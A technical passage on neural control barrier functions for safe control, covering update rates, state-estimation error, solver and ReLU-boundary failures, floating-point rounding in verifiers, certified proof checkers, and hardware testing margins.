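The first row shows the older method. The method in the second row multiplies the greatest distance the state can travel in one period by the condition's greatest change per unit of distance. Shrinkage is proportional to T for the third method and to T² for the last. In a simulated corridor 0.3 units wide, only the unicycles using the second-derivative condition got through.

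Those barrier functions were short formulas. For a neural b, the verifier would also have to bound the network's second derivatives, and a crude bound can force a very high update rate. The pendulum's angular acceleration can reach 52 radians per second squared. If the second derivative of b with respect to angular speed were −1 somewhere, that term could contribute about 2,700 to η. The margin of 0.05 that Wang and colleagues train towards would then require 27,000 updates a second. Bounding b̈ separately around each state, using the torque the controller actually applies there, should allow far slower updates.

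For convenience, other methods weaken the guarantee or change the condition. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) keeps the original condition and proves that a slightly larger set is invariant if the error from holding the control constant is small enough. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a positive constant to a discrete-time condition to cover the motion between updates. This method requires only a continuous barrier function, so it seems well suited to ReLU networks.

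An ordinary discrete-time certificate does not avoid the problem, because it covers only the states at the control updates and its model may be an approximation. For ẋ = x + u, the common approximation x⁺ = x + T(x + u) gives 0.997 from x = 0.9 with u = 0.07 and T = 0.1. The true next state is 1.002, just outside the largest invariant set.

### A state known only through sensors

The filter evaluates b and its gradient at an estimate of the state. Suppose the estimate is always 0.02 too low in the example with b = 0.81 − x² and α(b) = b. When the true state is 0.90, the filter uses 0.88 and permits a control of −0.86, but holding the state still requires −0.90. If the other controller keeps pushing outward, the state drifts out of the safe set and settles at 0.94.

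To fix this, the filter must choose one control that satisfies the condition at every state consistent with the estimate. If the estimate is 0.88 and the error is at most 0.02, those states include x = 0.90, so the filter limits the control to −0.90. The verifier must then prove that such a control exists for every possible estimate, which is harder than proving that each state has its own control.

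Box-by-box verification already tolerates some error in the state estimate. If a box passes with a single fixed control, that control works for every state in the box, so the controller only needs to know which box the state is in. Near an edge, the controller may be unable to tell which of two boxes contains the state, and their controls may differ. Overlapping the boxes by more than the estimation error would solve this but would require more boxes.

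The output-feedback proofs of Yang and colleagues, which treat the estimation error as part of the state, assume that only the initial conditions are uncertain. The observer uses the system's exact equations and noiseless sensor readings, so the error can shrink to zero. Sensor noise would keep disturbing the estimate, so it would have to be included among the verified inputs, as the disturbance w was. The four-dimensional pendulum problem would then have at least five dimensions.

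### The controller that actually runs

A valid neural CBF proves that a safe control exists. It proves nothing about a controller that ignores the network.

The aircraft network itself passed the verification of Zhang and colleagues, but dReal rejected it under its nominal controller. At the state dReal returned, (−0.20, 0, −0.73), b is 0.0033, so the aircraft is barely inside the certified set, and the nominal controller makes b fall at a rate of 1.30.

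The published control law outputs about 1.41 at that state, which implies that L_g b is about −0.93. A filter with α(b) = b would cut the output to 0.014. Without the filter, b would reach zero after about 0.0025 units of time if it kept falling at the same rate. Even a filter could fail here if it updated every 0.005 units and missed one update. Likewise, a policy trained behind a filter, such as the reinforcement learner of Wang and colleagues, loses the guarantee if the filter is removed after training.

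The filter is an optimisation program, and its solver can stop early or run out of time. If the solver's tolerance allows a constraint violation of up to 0.001 and γ = 0.5, b can fall to −0.002, by the same calculation as for a disturbance. Running out of time is more serious because the machine still needs a control. A machine with one input doesn't need a solver because the barrier condition sets a single upper or lower limit on u, and the filter only has to clip the requested control to that limit. With several inputs and box-shaped limits, the controller can fall back on the best corner of the box, which needs no solver and satisfies the condition wherever the verifier has proved it. The resulting control is jerky but reasonable in an emergency.

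ReLU networks add a difficulty at the boundaries between their activation regions. The filter that Zhang and colleagues propose solves one quadratic program for each region that contains the current state and applies the solution closest to the nominal control. A sampled state almost never lies exactly on a boundary, so in practice the filter solves the program for only one region and doesn't account for the region the state enters next.

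Near the right-hand corner of the diamond b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, a held control can carry the state out of the safe set. With the dynamics from the earlier example, the upper region's condition at (0.995, 0.005) allows any u up to −0.025. Holding u = −0.025 for 0.01 units of time moves the state across the hinge to about (1.005, −0.005), where b is −0.009. The lower region's condition would have required u to be about −1.97 or less. The second-derivative condition cannot prevent this exit, because the gradient of b jumps at the hinge and so η would have to be infinite.

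A filter can avoid this failure by enforcing the inequalities of every region that the state could reach before the next update. With u = −1.97 in the example, b rises to about 0.01. The filter solves one program with more constraints instead of several separate programs. At a notch, though, the regions' inequalities may have no common solution, in which case the designer would have to reshape the network or commit to one side well before the state gets there.

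### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Verifiers and controllers both compute with rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong. They searched for inputs to a pretrained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

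The deployed network also rounds, so a more careful verifier would not fully solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of additions also matters, and parallel hardware may change that order from run to run. They used such effects to build classifiers whose behaviour depends on the hardware and software that run them. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed network's output correctly. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the proof would still be about a different function from the deployed one.

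These were deliberate attacks, and a barrier network trained without such tampering should be much less fragile. If a filter adds 36 numbers of size at most 1 in single precision, the standard bound on the rounding error is about 0.00008, far below a margin of 0.05. Rounding is dangerous when large terms nearly cancel or when the certificate has no margin. A verifier could bound the rounding error and subtract it from the margin. This is easier if the controller always adds in the same order, which is practical for a network with 36 neurons because it hardly needs parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which allows a bound on the rounding error.

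Software bugs are probably a larger risk than rounding. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature verifier would be close to infeasible, because such programs are large and run on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For example, it can output the Farkas multipliers from the ReLU conditions. Finding them may take a long search, but a checker only has to multiply, add and confirm the contradiction, and it can use exact fractions when the data are rational.

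Proof checkers must also be verified. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the proof checker in Marabou, a solver for neural networks, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports on a replacement, the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean 4, a theorem prover whose proofs depend on a small trusted core, to check bounds of the kind that CROWN produces. It also addresses differences between the network that the verifier reads and the one that runs. For instance, exporting a network by recording one run can miss a branch that the run did not take, so a controller that clips its torque with an "if" statement might never clip it in the exported version. *TorchLean* uses the same definition of the network to run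 it and to check the proof, but its fast GPU routines remain outside the proof.

No checker can detect that an engineer specified the wrong theorem to prove. In the aircraft result of Wu and colleagues, a coding error gave a sound solver the wrong region, and a correct proof for that region would have passed every check.

### Tests on hardware

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. tested their verified networks only in simulation, where the machine matches the model by construction. Ames et al. (2016) described experiments on a real walking robot and real scale cars, but the barrier functions were not neural networks. Those experiments are good evidence that a filter can run fast enough on a real machine, but they provide no evidence about whether the guarantee proved for a neural certificate holds on one.

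A hardware run without a collision would not settle that either, because an unverified network can also avoid collisions on the tested trajectories. It is more useful to measure the quantities that the proof assumes are bounded: the difference between the real and predicted acceleration, the longest gap between updates, and the largest estimation error. If any measurement exceeds its assumed limit, the proof does not apply to that machine.

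These errors all reduce the same margin. For b = 0.81 − x² with γ = 1, a disturbance of 0.02 reduces it by about 0.036 at the boundary, and updating 100 times a second reduces it by 0.053. The condition changes by at most 7.4 per unit of x, so an estimation error of 0.005 reduces the margin by up to 0.037. The total reduction is roughly 0.13 out of a margin of 0.18, ignoring interactions between the errors. If hardware tests showed an estimation error of 0.015 instead, the total would rise to 0.20, more than the margin, and the designer would need a smaller certified set, a better sensor or faster updates.
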